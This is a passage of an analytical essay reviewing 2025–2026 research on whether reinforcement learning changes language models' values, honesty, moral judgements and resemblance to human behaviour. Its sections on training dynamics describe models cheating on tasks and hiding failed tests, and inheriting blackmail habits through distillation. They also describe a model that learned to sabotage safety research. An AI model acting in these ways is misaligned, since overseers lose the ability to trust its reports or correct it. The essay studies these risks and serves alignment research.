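A $\beta$ of 0.25 is a far stronger penalty than developers use. DeepSeek used 0.001, and Cho and colleagues used 0.001 or less in their own runs. At 0.001, an advantage of one percentage point for dishonest paths multiplies the odds against honesty by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The odds go from 4 to 1 in favour of honesty to about 5,500 to 1 against. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum, but at such a small $\beta$ the formula guarantees stability only for traits that have almost no relation to success.

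For traits that do affect success, Cho and colleagues give a second limit based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. In the example above, this limit is 1.12, which rules nothing out because no share can change by more than 1.

The result also depends on what counts as a path. In the table, an honest attempt succeeds only by luck, so the only way to succeed more often is to be honest less often. If training can also pick out the honest attempts that work, the calculation should treat each complete response as its own path, with a success rate of 0 or 1. The honest share then falls only to 67% and stays near that level however small $\beta$ becomes. Honesty survives much better when a model can learn to succeed honestly. The toy model of reward-seeking predicts the same when the "local skill" improves quickly.

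### Prompts outside the training set

The biggest omission is the effect of training on prompts outside the training set. The derivation finds the best policy for each prompt separately, and on a prompt with no reward, the best policy is the starting one. The formula therefore predicts that training a model on algebra will not change how it answers a question about euthanasia.

Training can't change a neural network's answer to one prompt in isolation, because the same weights produce all its answers. An update that makes a model test its roots could also make it blunter or more suspicious of a user, and the formula doesn't determine whether it will. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it measures divergence only on the training prompts. In Anthropic's experiment with exploitable coding tasks, the model learned to sabotage safety research even though it received no reward for doing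 so.

The theorem explains why a trait might remain unchanged on the training problems, but most of the concern is about behavior outside them. Cho and colleagues tested responses to harmful requests and found little change after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. This is evidence about their training runs and doesn't follow from the theorem in any meaningful way.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

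If reasoning training only reweights outputs that the base model could already produce, a reasoning model should solve nothing that its base model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Researchers check this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), earlier work found that standard outcome-based training often raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large $k$ no better than the base model's, and sometimes worse. This is expected because the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. The paper argues that training needs some outside structure to get past this limit.

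Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The base model's default answer to each problem was wrong, but it was right in 23.5% of single attempts and solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Du and colleagues also tracked internal features in a closely related Qwen model. The features that grew most during reinforcement learning represented layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. When they artificially added these features to the model without that training, its score under a strict grader, which required both the right answer and the right format, rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as after reinforcement learning. The score improved much less under a lenient grader that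 ignored layout. A good part of the early "reasoning gain" therefore came from the model learning to present answers in the format the strict grader required.

The amount of training matters, though. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy under the lenient grader rose from 30% to 41%, which can't be due to layout. They also cite earlier work reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve.

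Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, show how small the difference between a base model and its trained version can be. Reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the responses but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

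These results support the reweighting view only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues also tried sharpening the base model, which makes its likely responses even likelier, and this brought no consistent gain on the competition problems. The trained model was making some choices that the base model would not have made on its own. The substituted tokens also affected everything after them, and the average response grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly the length of the trained model's. A small edit can therefore redirect a whole response, and one different word may be enough to change whether a model reports a failed test. I don't think the small size of reinforcement learning's changes is much of a reason not to worry about values, though people sometimes cite it as one.

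Sampling also limits what reinforcement learning can teach a model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports this with models that choose between a tool that usually works, such as a key, and an alternative, such as a hammer, under rules that occasionally change. Before reinforcement learning, a model that had seen the key fail once, under a rule that changes 5% of the time, gave the hammer a probability of 22%, close to the 21% given by the ideal calculation. Reinforcement learning turned this hedging into firm decisions and closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. But when the switch to the alternative appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it.

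That threshold is specific to those runs, and large developers sample far more. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 attempts at each problem over 10,400 steps, so even at one problem per step it would have included more than 166,000 attempts. A vice that appears once in 10,000 attempts would have turned up about 16 times. In the experiments that produced the threshold, a switch that training had reinforced carried over to rules on which the model had never tried it, so a rare behaviour may need to succeed in only a few places to spread.

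Part of the dispute over whether reasoning training creates new abilities is about wording. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten million attempts, too rarely for researchers to observe. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will find the whole solution 60% of the time. It is correct to call this either a new ability or a reweighting of existing ones. The same arithmetic applies to a deception made of ten familiar steps. If a base model never carried it out in a few hundred samples, that wouldn't show that reinforcement learning had to invent it, or that the base model was safe to train.

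### Stances learned in fine-tuning

The most detailed evidence on values themselves comes from Bhatia and colleagues. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and the models took on the slant of their fine-tuning data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive, which fits the different shifts the two datasets produced.

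Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference optimization to the fine-tuned models, using two popular datasets. They describe the further drift as minimal or absent. This somewhat understates it, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, and they treat a shift of 0.38 during fine-tuning as large. Still, most changes were smaller, and they explain this convincingly by pointing out that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style.

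To test that explanation, they built 9,453 prompts, each with one response for a position and one against it. The effect of training a small Llama model to prefer the supportive responses on immigration depended on the method. Direct preference optimization raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.53. SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model, raised it by 0.15. Proximal policy optimization, which uses a separate reward model and a divergence penalty, didn't change it. Weakening the penalty allowed more drift.

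This is the covariance result in a different setting. Training can change a model's stance a lot if stance determines which response wins, but the training signal favors no stance if the two are unrelated. By analogy, rewarding correct algebra should not change a model's views on immigration. But Bhatia and colleagues did not test outcome rewards, and honesty and caution may be harder than stance to separate from which response wins.

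Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* comes closer to a direct test. The company's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions of each model scored similarly on all the tests, which surprised the team. They warn against assuming this holds for other model families or later Gemini models.

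This is the best evidence for inheritance in large commercial models, and it covers cheating, where one would most expect reinforcement learning to matter. However, distillation complicates this evidence because it can pass on the habits of the teacher, the model that wrote the examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, by the same team, describes this effect.

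After fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. To study these odd habits, the team fine-tuned the pretrained model again on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. Both habits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original responses. Removing the suspicious examples hardly reduced the habits, but replacing the responses in those examples did. Role-play examples, about 5% of the total, mattered most for blackmail.

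If the teacher acquired a habit through reinforcement learning, the student inherits it through fine-tuning. A comparison of the student's training stages will then attribute the habit to fine-tuning, which is true of the student but misleading about where the habit first came from. Google DeepMind's team note that this inheritance can also be useful, because a developer can train a good behaviour into the teacher once and pass it on. Reinforcement learning could therefore have shaped Gemini's values a generation earlier, despite the finding that fine-tuning sets them.

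### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build reward models by fine-tuning language models on people's choices, but the models' scores still reflect their pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer.

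Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". In one pair, the same developer had trained both models on the same preference data. The average difference was moderate (about 0.4 standard deviations), and the underlying pretrained models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words. When the researchers trained their own reward models with matching data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable.

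Across Llama and Gemma chat models of many sizes, the gap between "freedom" and "love" was generally wider in larger models. This might mean that scale strengthens inherited values. However, the score gives more weight to words that a model is confident about, so larger models could show a wider gap just because they are more confident in the same answer.

A program that checks answers has no such bias, so a model inherits values this way during outcome-based training only when a reward model supplies part of the reward, as in the last stage of R1's training. More generally, inherited values need not be human values in any strong sense. Llama and Gemma were both trained on large amounts of human writing but ended up with different priorities. A reasoning model that keeps its base model's values keeps whatever values the developer's choice of training text produced.

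*Alignment Pretraining* shows this with a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. Removing most of the discussion of AI made the models misbehave less, and so did adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI. Later assistant training shrank these differences. But after further harmless fine-tuning, the models moved back toward their rates of misbehaviour from before assistant training, so that training had evidently hidden the inherited tendency more than removed it.

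Politeness gives another view of what survives. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used scenarios in which, say, someone asks what you thought of their cake and you would give it one star out of five. People who want to be both truthful and kind tend to answer indirectly, with something like "not amazing". A standard model from psychology explains such choices by giving each possible remark $u$ a total value:

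$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three terms measure how well the remark informs the listener, how good it makes them feel, and how well it shows what the speaker is trying to do. The weights $\omega$ represent how much the speaker cares about each. Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights from language models' choices among eight remarks.

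Eight training runs covered every combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. By the end, the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the method. The starting models had already been through their companies' assistant training, so the results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. The runs also used preference optimization, with no rewards for correct answers.

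Murthy and colleagues also tested commercial models, but in these the reasoning versions gave more weight to informing the listener and less to kindness. Only the Anthropic comparison used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without reasoning. The Google and OpenAI comparisons used different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so the shift could come from training, written reasoning or something unrelated. The result still counts against the view that reasoning leaves values entirely unchanged, since the trade-off between truth and kindness has no obvious connection with mathematics.

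### How starting tendencies grow

Even when two behaviours earn the same reward, reinforcement learning may not keep them in their original proportions. The research group Geodesic shows why with a very simple learner, its toy model of the "rich-get-richer" effect. Each behaviour $i$ has a parameter $\theta_i$, and its probability $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If $R_i$ is the behaviour's reward and $J$ the current average reward, following the gradient uphill gives

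$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(R_i - J)$$

The $\pi_i$ at the front is there because a behaviour has to occur before training can reinforce it. For two behaviours $a$ and $b$ that both earn $R$, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (\pi_a - \pi_b)(R - J)$$

While some attempts still fail, $R$ is above the average, so the ratio moves further in favour of whichever behaviour is already more common.

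Suppose a model fails in 90% of its attempts, succeeds honestly in 8% and succeeds dishonestly in 2%, so honest attempts make up 80% of its successes. Under these equations, that share reaches 96% by the time the model succeeds nine times in ten, and 99% when it succeeds 99 times in 100. If the model instead starts with 2% honest and 8% dishonest successes, the dishonest share grows in the same way.

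Cho and colleagues' formula would leave the split among successes at 80 to 20 in both cases. The two results are compatible because the formula describes where training with a penalty would eventually settle, while Geodesic's equations describe how the proportions change during training without one. A penalty would eventually pull the proportions back, but very slowly if $\beta$ is 0.001. If the developer has dropped the penalty, this wouldn't happen at all. Geodesic's equations are therefore probably the better guide for most current recipes.

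Amplification can cause a model's values to drift even when all of them are inherited, because their strengths can become quite different from those in the base model. This would also explain how two developers could apply similar rewards and get models with different characters. Chance can produce such differences too. When Geodesic simulated training with small samples, runs that began with two behaviours exactly balanced often ended with one far ahead, depending on which happened to appear in the first few steps.

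Starting out with good behaviour protects a model less when bad behaviour earns more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks properly but can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating and honest work start out equally common, the model learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare, the model first learns to do the work properly, then switches to cheating with enough further training. Researchers who stopped training before the switch would conclude that the inherited values had survived.

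The same equations apply to motives that earn the same reward, such as helping the user and pleasing the grader. The motive that is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the training curves look identical either way.

Geodesic offers this as an illustration, not proof about language models. The learner has a separate parameter for every behaviour and only one task, and the strength of the effect depends on that design. In a real network, honest and dishonest solutions share most of their parameters, so practising one may improve the other. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that found similar dynamics in language models, but the researchers had built those models as mixtures of two characters.

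Geodesic wrote when it announced its research programme that the field had not yet seriously tested how far a good starting point lasts through reinforcement learning for capabilities. The models from *Alignment Pretraining* would suit this test because they differ only in their training text about AI. Researchers could put each model through the same long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and measure misbehaviour throughout. If the differences in misbehaviour between the models stayed the same, the reweighting formula would describe the result well. If the differences widened, starting tendencies would be growing, as Geodesic predicts. If they shrank, the rewards would be overriding the inherited tendencies.

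## Resemblance to human behaviour and moral judgement

Two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether reasoning models are less like people. In January, Takemoto reported in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* that reasoning models come closer to people's average moral preferences than other models of the same size. In May, Binz and colleagues found that every kind of post-training they examined, including reasoning training, made models worse at predicting what people do. Both findings are probably right, because the studies use different baselines and different measures of closeness to people.

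### Predicting individual responses

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of datasets with transcripts from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments and 25.9 million responses. The tasks include learning games, word judgements, memory tests, economic games and moral dilemmas. The researchers set aside a tenth of the participants in each dataset, up to 100, and scored the models only on those people.

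The score, $L$, is the pretraining loss averaged over the human responses alone, so lower is better. The best model overall was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 1.557. It therefore gave people's actual responses a geometric mean probability of about 21%. Some of the tasks ask for free word associations, which nobody could predict reliably, so this result is better than it sounds.

Reasoning models can't reason in this test, so any loss in how well they predict people comes from changes that training made to their weights. The plain transcript format doesn't seem to hold chat models back, since they predicted people better without the chat format used in their training.

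To compare a finished model with its base model, Binz and colleagues use Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores:

$$d = \frac{\overline{L}_{\text{post-trained}} - \overline{L}_{\text{base}}}{s}$$

The loss of fit, measured as $d$, was calculated separately for each experiment and then averaged. It was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added training on images. All three are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. If the scores followed bell curves, a $d$ of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the reasoning model was worse than a random score from its base model 54% of the time.

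However, $s$ includes a lot of variation unrelated to training, because some people are much harder to predict than others whichever model is used. This means $d$ can be small even when the loss is very consistent, and the base model did win almost every direct comparison.

Overconfidence could explain why post-trained models have higher loss, but on its own it would not make their guesses less accurate. If 70% of people pick option A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.95 guesses correctly just as often as one that gives it 0.7.

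Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence alone explained the loss. In experiments with a fixed set of options, they found that the post-trained models' guesses were worse too, so post-training changed which response the models predicted as well as how confident they were in it. Overconfidence is therefore not the only cause, but the check doesn't show how much of the loss comes from it. Researchers could measure this by rescaling each model's confidence to fit people as well as possible before comparing the scores.

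### How much reasoning training adds

At face value, nearly four-fifths of the loss (0.11 out of 0.14) appears in models without dedicated reasoning training. The remaining 0.03 is weak evidence that reasoning training adds to the loss, because Binz and colleagues don't list the models behind each average or test the difference between the two averages. A news account, The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, nevertheless describes the effect as "hitting hardest with reasoning models".

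The two averages could differ even if reasoning training did nothing, because they may cover different base models. Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models alone have an average gap of 0.13. If most of the reasoning models in the study were built on Qwen3, the fair comparison would be between 0.14 and 0.13. Isolating the effect of reasoning training requires comparing a chat model and a reasoning model built on the same base, experiment by experiment. The two sizes of Olmo 3 would allow this.

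The figure of 0.11 may also overstate the gap without reasoning training. The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models widened with each generation, most sharply between Qwen2.5 (0.04) and Qwen3 (0.13), and was largest in Qwen3.5. But the large Qwen3.5 model has a thinking mode, so its developers evidently trained it to reason. If the Qwen3.5 models in the comparison were also trained to reason, the "instruction-tuned" gap in that generation already reflects some reasoning training. The two categories are therefore less distinct than their names suggest, though this doesn't make the comparison between 0.11 and 0.14 reliable.

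According to The Decoder's reading of the charts, the average loss was 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning problems and 0.18 for language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's mental shortcuts and that reasoning training overwrites them in favour of correct answers. This is plausible for the reasoning problems, but it doesn't explain the larger loss in language tasks, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is a word, where rewards for correct mathematics have no obvious relevance. A model that has simply moved away from predicting ordinary text would probably do worse on such tasks.

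Studies that follow a single model through its training stages also find that much of the change comes early. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 training pipelines, answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before preference optimization or outcome-based reinforcement learning.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text, while OLMo 2 models write stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and preference optimization by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference optimization had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. Models can therefore lose a lot of their variety before they are trained with rewards for right answers, although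 less varied stories aren't the same as worse predictions of people.

### Training on what people do

Post-training can also make a model more humanlike. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on transcripts from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments that weren't in its training set, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, by an average $d$ of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true improvement is plausibly between 0.08 and 0.48. Even the low end would be an improvement, which counts against the idea that any training after pretraining must make models less like people.

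*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) extends this to Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The versions fine-tuned on Psych-101 beat others fine-tuned for general instruction-following or reasoning. Some of the competing models use different base versions, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but the result agrees with the Centaur result.

The difference may depend on whether models are trained on what people do or on what they like. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tests this with questions from online forums. Training models to reproduce people's answers made their responses harder to distinguish from human ones and brought their length and variety closer to human levels. This held in all four tests, including the two that used questions from a different forum. Preference optimization that favoured a person's answer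 over the model's own had smaller and less consistent effects. Ordinary training on human preferences didn't make models' behaviour more humanlike, and sometimes made it less so.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning has neither kind of target, so any resemblance to people must remain from earlier training stages. Restoring that resemblance by prompting seems difficult. When Binz and colleagues told models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, the fit changed by no more than 0.02 in either direction.

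### Distance from average moral preferences

Takemoto's study uses the Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million decisions about which people a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The groups at risk differ in up to nine respects, including age, sex, number and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto gave standard models 10,000 such dilemmas and reasoning models the first 5,000 of these.

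For each of the nine factors, the analysis estimates how much a change in that factor alters the probability of being saved. If a model saves the young group in 70% of the dilemmas that set young against old, and the old group in 30%, the effect of age is 0.4. The nine effects $a_1, \dots, a_9$ describe the model's moral preferences, and its distance from people is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(a_k^{\text{model}} - a_k^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

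Takemoto tested 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that $D$, the distance between a model and people, was roughly proportional to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters. Since $10^{-0.10}$ is 0.79, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to people. Size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of $D$.

The largest models' moral judgements are still quite far from people's. Takemoto's simplest fitted equation gives a distance of 1.39 at 1 billion parameters and 0.71 at 1 trillion. Dividing by three, the square root of the number of factors, gives the typical error on each factor, which falls from about 46 percentage points to 24. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), an earlier study of 52 models from the same research group, found a similar trend with size, but it also found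 that many models put too much weight on particular ethical principles.

To separate size from reasoning, Takemoto fitted a regression that allows for differences between model families:

$$\log_{10} D = 0.033 - 0.120\,\log_{10} S + 0.033\,t - 0.156\,R + 0.057\,R\,\log_{10} S$$

Here $t$ is the release date in years, and $R$ is 1 for a reasoning configuration and 0 for a standard one. The last term is the interaction between size and reasoning, so the total effect of reasoning is $-0.156 + 0.057\log_{10} S$.

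Turning this into percentages requires knowing the units of $S$. The table of coefficients describes the variable as the logarithm of the number of parameters, but only billions of parameters make sense. If $S$ were the raw number, a model with 1 billion parameters would have a logarithm of 9, and reasoning would make its distance from people 2.3 times as large. Takemoto's own chart shows the opposite, with small reasoning models closer to people than small standard ones. Measured in billions, the equation implies the following:

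| Parameters | Effect of reasoning on distance from people |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | −30% |
| 10 billion | −20% |
| 100 billion | −9% |
| 1 trillion | +4% |

The effect crosses zero at about 550 billion parameters, but this estimate is too uncertain to conclude that reasoning makes larger models less humanlike. The interaction of 0.057 has a standard error of 0.025, and values within its 95% interval would put the crossing point anywhere from about 30 billion parameters to impractically large sizes. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are also outsiders' estimates.

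The regression may be too complicated for the data. It estimates a correlation of exactly −1 between the families' starting levels and their slopes, which usually means there are too few observations to estimate both. The 75 configurations also aren't independent, since some of them are the same weights with thinking on and off. The broad trend with size is convincing, but the results don't convincingly show exactly how the effect of reasoning depends on size.

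It's also unclear how much of the trend reflects moral values. For a model that chose at random, all nine effects would be zero, so its choices could differ greatly from people's without it having any objectionable values. Larger models may come closer to human choices partly because they make fewer mistakes about who is in which group. Writing out the scenario first would reduce those mistakes and would help small models most, which is the pattern Takemoto found.

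### Why both results can hold

Binz and colleagues compare each finished model with its own base model. Takemoto mostly leaves out base models because they have trouble answering questionnaires, so the results can't show how much post-training reduces a model's resemblance to people. Even if post-training made every model less like people, the larger chat models might still resemble them more than the smaller ones do.

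The two studies also measure different kinds of resemblance. In a hypothetical Moral Machine experiment, each person saves the group crossing legally with a probability of 0.7. A model also saves that group in 70% of dilemmas, but it follows a fixed rule that depends on some irrelevant detail of the wording. The people and the model both have an effect of 0.4 for legality, so the model matches people exactly on that factor.

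The rule does very badly on Binz and colleagues' measure. It agrees with any given person's choice 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$). If the model gives its own choice a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 1.94, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each option a probability of 0.5. A model can therefore match people's average preferences exactly and still score worse than chance at predicting individuals' choices.

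Psych-201 includes data from the Moral Machine, so at least for moral judgement, the disagreement isn't due to the two studies using different people. Binz and colleagues report that post-training reduced the fit in every domain, including moral judgement.

Third, "reasoning" refers to different things in the two studies. Binz and colleagues score reasoning models without letting them reason, which isolates the effect of training on the weights. Takemoto lets them reason, and codes $R$ as 1 both for dedicated reasoning models and for models in thinking mode. A model with its thinking switched off counts as standard, even though it has had reasoning training. Takemoto's coefficient therefore mostly measures the difference between answers given after written reasoning and answers given without it, so even an accurate estimate could tell us very little about how outcome-based reinforcement learning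 affects values.

A third large study makes this reconciliation more credible. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, matched 120 base models with finished versions from the same developers and had them predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining. In 213 of 235 valid comparisons, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions than the finished version's did.

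The result reversed for games played only once, where the finished models won the comparison about four times as often as the base models. They also did better on simple choices between gambles. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave, which is a good guide to simple, isolated decisions but not to situations where people retaliate, return favours and react to what happened earlier.

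The one-shot results use the share of people who made each choice, while the repeated games use individual decisions, so the two differ in averaging as well as in history. But the finished models also did better in the first round of the repeated games, where the data are individual decisions and there is no history yet. This suggests that the history matters more than the averaging. A Moral Machine dilemma is a one-off decision, and Takemoto compares models with the average person, so finished models should do well on that test. Psych-201 contains whole sessions, in which each response can depend on the ones before.

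The difference in methods may also explain why older work credited post-training with making models more humanlike. Coda-Forno et al. (2024) tested 40 models on tasks from psychology in *CogBench* and found that both size and reinforcement learning from human feedback (preference optimization with a reward model) were important for making behaviour more humanlike. *CogBench* measured how models behave when they are given a task themselves, which puts base models at a disadvantage regardless of what they have learned about people.

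The studies mostly agree on the effect of scale. Newer Qwen base models predict people better than older ones, and larger chat models are closer to average moral preferences. Neither result suggests that pretraining scale by itself makes models less like people. However, Shapira and colleagues found that the base models' advantage in repeated games grows with size. If that holds more widely, larger models gain more resemblance to people from pretraining and then lose more of it in post-training, so scale and post-training would interact.

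### The same weights with and without thinking

Takemoto's comparison mixes the effects of training and thinking. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, May 2026) looks at thinking separately, using five commercial models and 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current policy questions. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the majority verdict changed between modes, and the share in which the model changed the ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, that it named as its basis.

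| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking rarely changed the verdict. It changed the justification more often, which fits the idea that models can describe the same decision in several moral vocabularies. Some of these changes were probably noise, since even within a single mode the three verdicts differed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the named theory varied in up to 22. Madur doesn't report a comparison of two separate batches of instant answers, which would show how many majorities change by chance.

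The models also did very different amounts of thinking. Claude's 33 tokens are about two sentences, and Qwen wrote 80 times as much. The two models that reasoned at greatest length changed their verdicts most, but Gemini reasoned far more than GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. With only five models, each from a different company, we can't separate the effect of length from the models' other differences. Gemini's "instant" setting also allows minimal thinking, so its 1% may understate the effect of thinking.

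Madur's most interesting claim is that thinking helps models agree on hard cases. The five models make ten pairs, and on the 21 scenarios where they disagreed in instant mode, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with thinking. Madur is cautious about this result because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Caution is also warranted because the 21 scenarios were selected for disagreement. If some of that disagreement was due to chance, it would shrink on a second attempt with or without thinking. All five models agreed on the other 79 scenarios in instant mode, so agreement there could only fall, and it fell in four of them. Across all 100 scenarios, a standard measure of agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

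The evidence on consistency is similarly limited. Ten scenarios each had three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race or nationality. With thinking on, the number of scenarios in which a model treated the versions differently fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. It stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Madur calls thinking mode a defensible default where fairness matters, but this judgement is based on a net change of four scenarios across five models. In another consistency test, which used ten pairs of reworded scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek each did slightly worse with thinking on.

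These small effects agree with Takemoto's regression, which predicts that reasoning would change the distance from people by only about 2% for a model the size of Qwen3.5-397B. The agreement is loose because Madur has no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether the changed verdicts moved toward people or away from them. The comparison also can't show what reasoning training did, since all five models had already had it.

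### Dilemmas that separate intuition from calculation

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, does compare models with people, and its result looks like the opposite of Takemoto's. Across taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI, models answering without reasoning were closer to human intuitions. Reasoning models leaned toward judging acts by their consequences or by explicit rules, and sometimes overrode autonomy and privacy.

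The abstract attributes the shift to "reasoning capabilities", but the experiment it describes prompted models for either quick answers or explicit reasoning. This provides evidence about the effect of reasoning before answering more than the effect of reasoning training. The abstract also gives no effect sizes, so the result deserves less weight than Takemoto's results from 75 configurations or Madur's published response data.

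The choice of dilemmas could explain the conflict. In the Moral Machine, most people prefer to save more lives, so a model that counts lives more strictly will often move closer to their view. In a typical taboo dilemma, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Many people think this is wrong although nobody is harmed, so a model that looks only for harm will disagree with them. In Awad and colleagues' trolley problems, reasoning that favoured saving the greater number would bring a model closer to the majority in the switch case but further from the evenly divided public in the Footbridge case.

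However, reasoning may not make models favour the greater number. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of earlier work on OpenAI's models, concludes that reasoning made answers more decisive and less dependent on framing, but not more utilitarian. On the switch version of the trolley problem, the reasoning models always chose to divert the trolley, but so did GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model. GPT-4o sometimes refused or wavered on the original wording, but it diverted the trolley almost every time when the question was put more neutrally.

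Greater decisiveness is enough to move a model away from the spread of human answers, but this applies to GPT-4o-mini, a chat model, as much as to the reasoning models. In this case at least, GPT-4o-mini reached the extreme without any reasoning training.

All of these comparisons rely on well-known dilemmas, which could make models look more humanlike than they are. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and collected new ratings from people and models. Human and model ratings were significantly less similar after the rewording, though the size of the drop varied between models. A program generates Takemoto's dilemmas from combinations of factors, which avoids exact repetition, but the format is well known and the human results have been public since 2018. If larger models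 have learned more about those results, they could match human preferences partly because they know how people answered in the Moral Machine, and that knowledge wouldn't necessarily help with a dilemma that nobody has written about.

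## Risk-taking and cooperation

A model can calculate the best choice in a gamble or cooperation game if the aim is to finish with the most money or points, but it cannot do this for most moral dilemmas. Reasoning training rewards models for reaching calculable answers, so any effect it has on preferences should be fairly easy to see in gambles and cooperation games.

### Choosing between gambles

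In a February 2026 study, Ge and colleagues asked 20 models and 360 people in the United States to choose between two options, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a guaranteed 3,500. They used three such pairs and also presented each one as a choice between losses.

A payoff maximizer chooses the option with the higher average payoff. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 on average, so the maximizer always takes it. With losses, it always accepts the certain loss of 3,500, because it would lose 4,000 on average by gambling.

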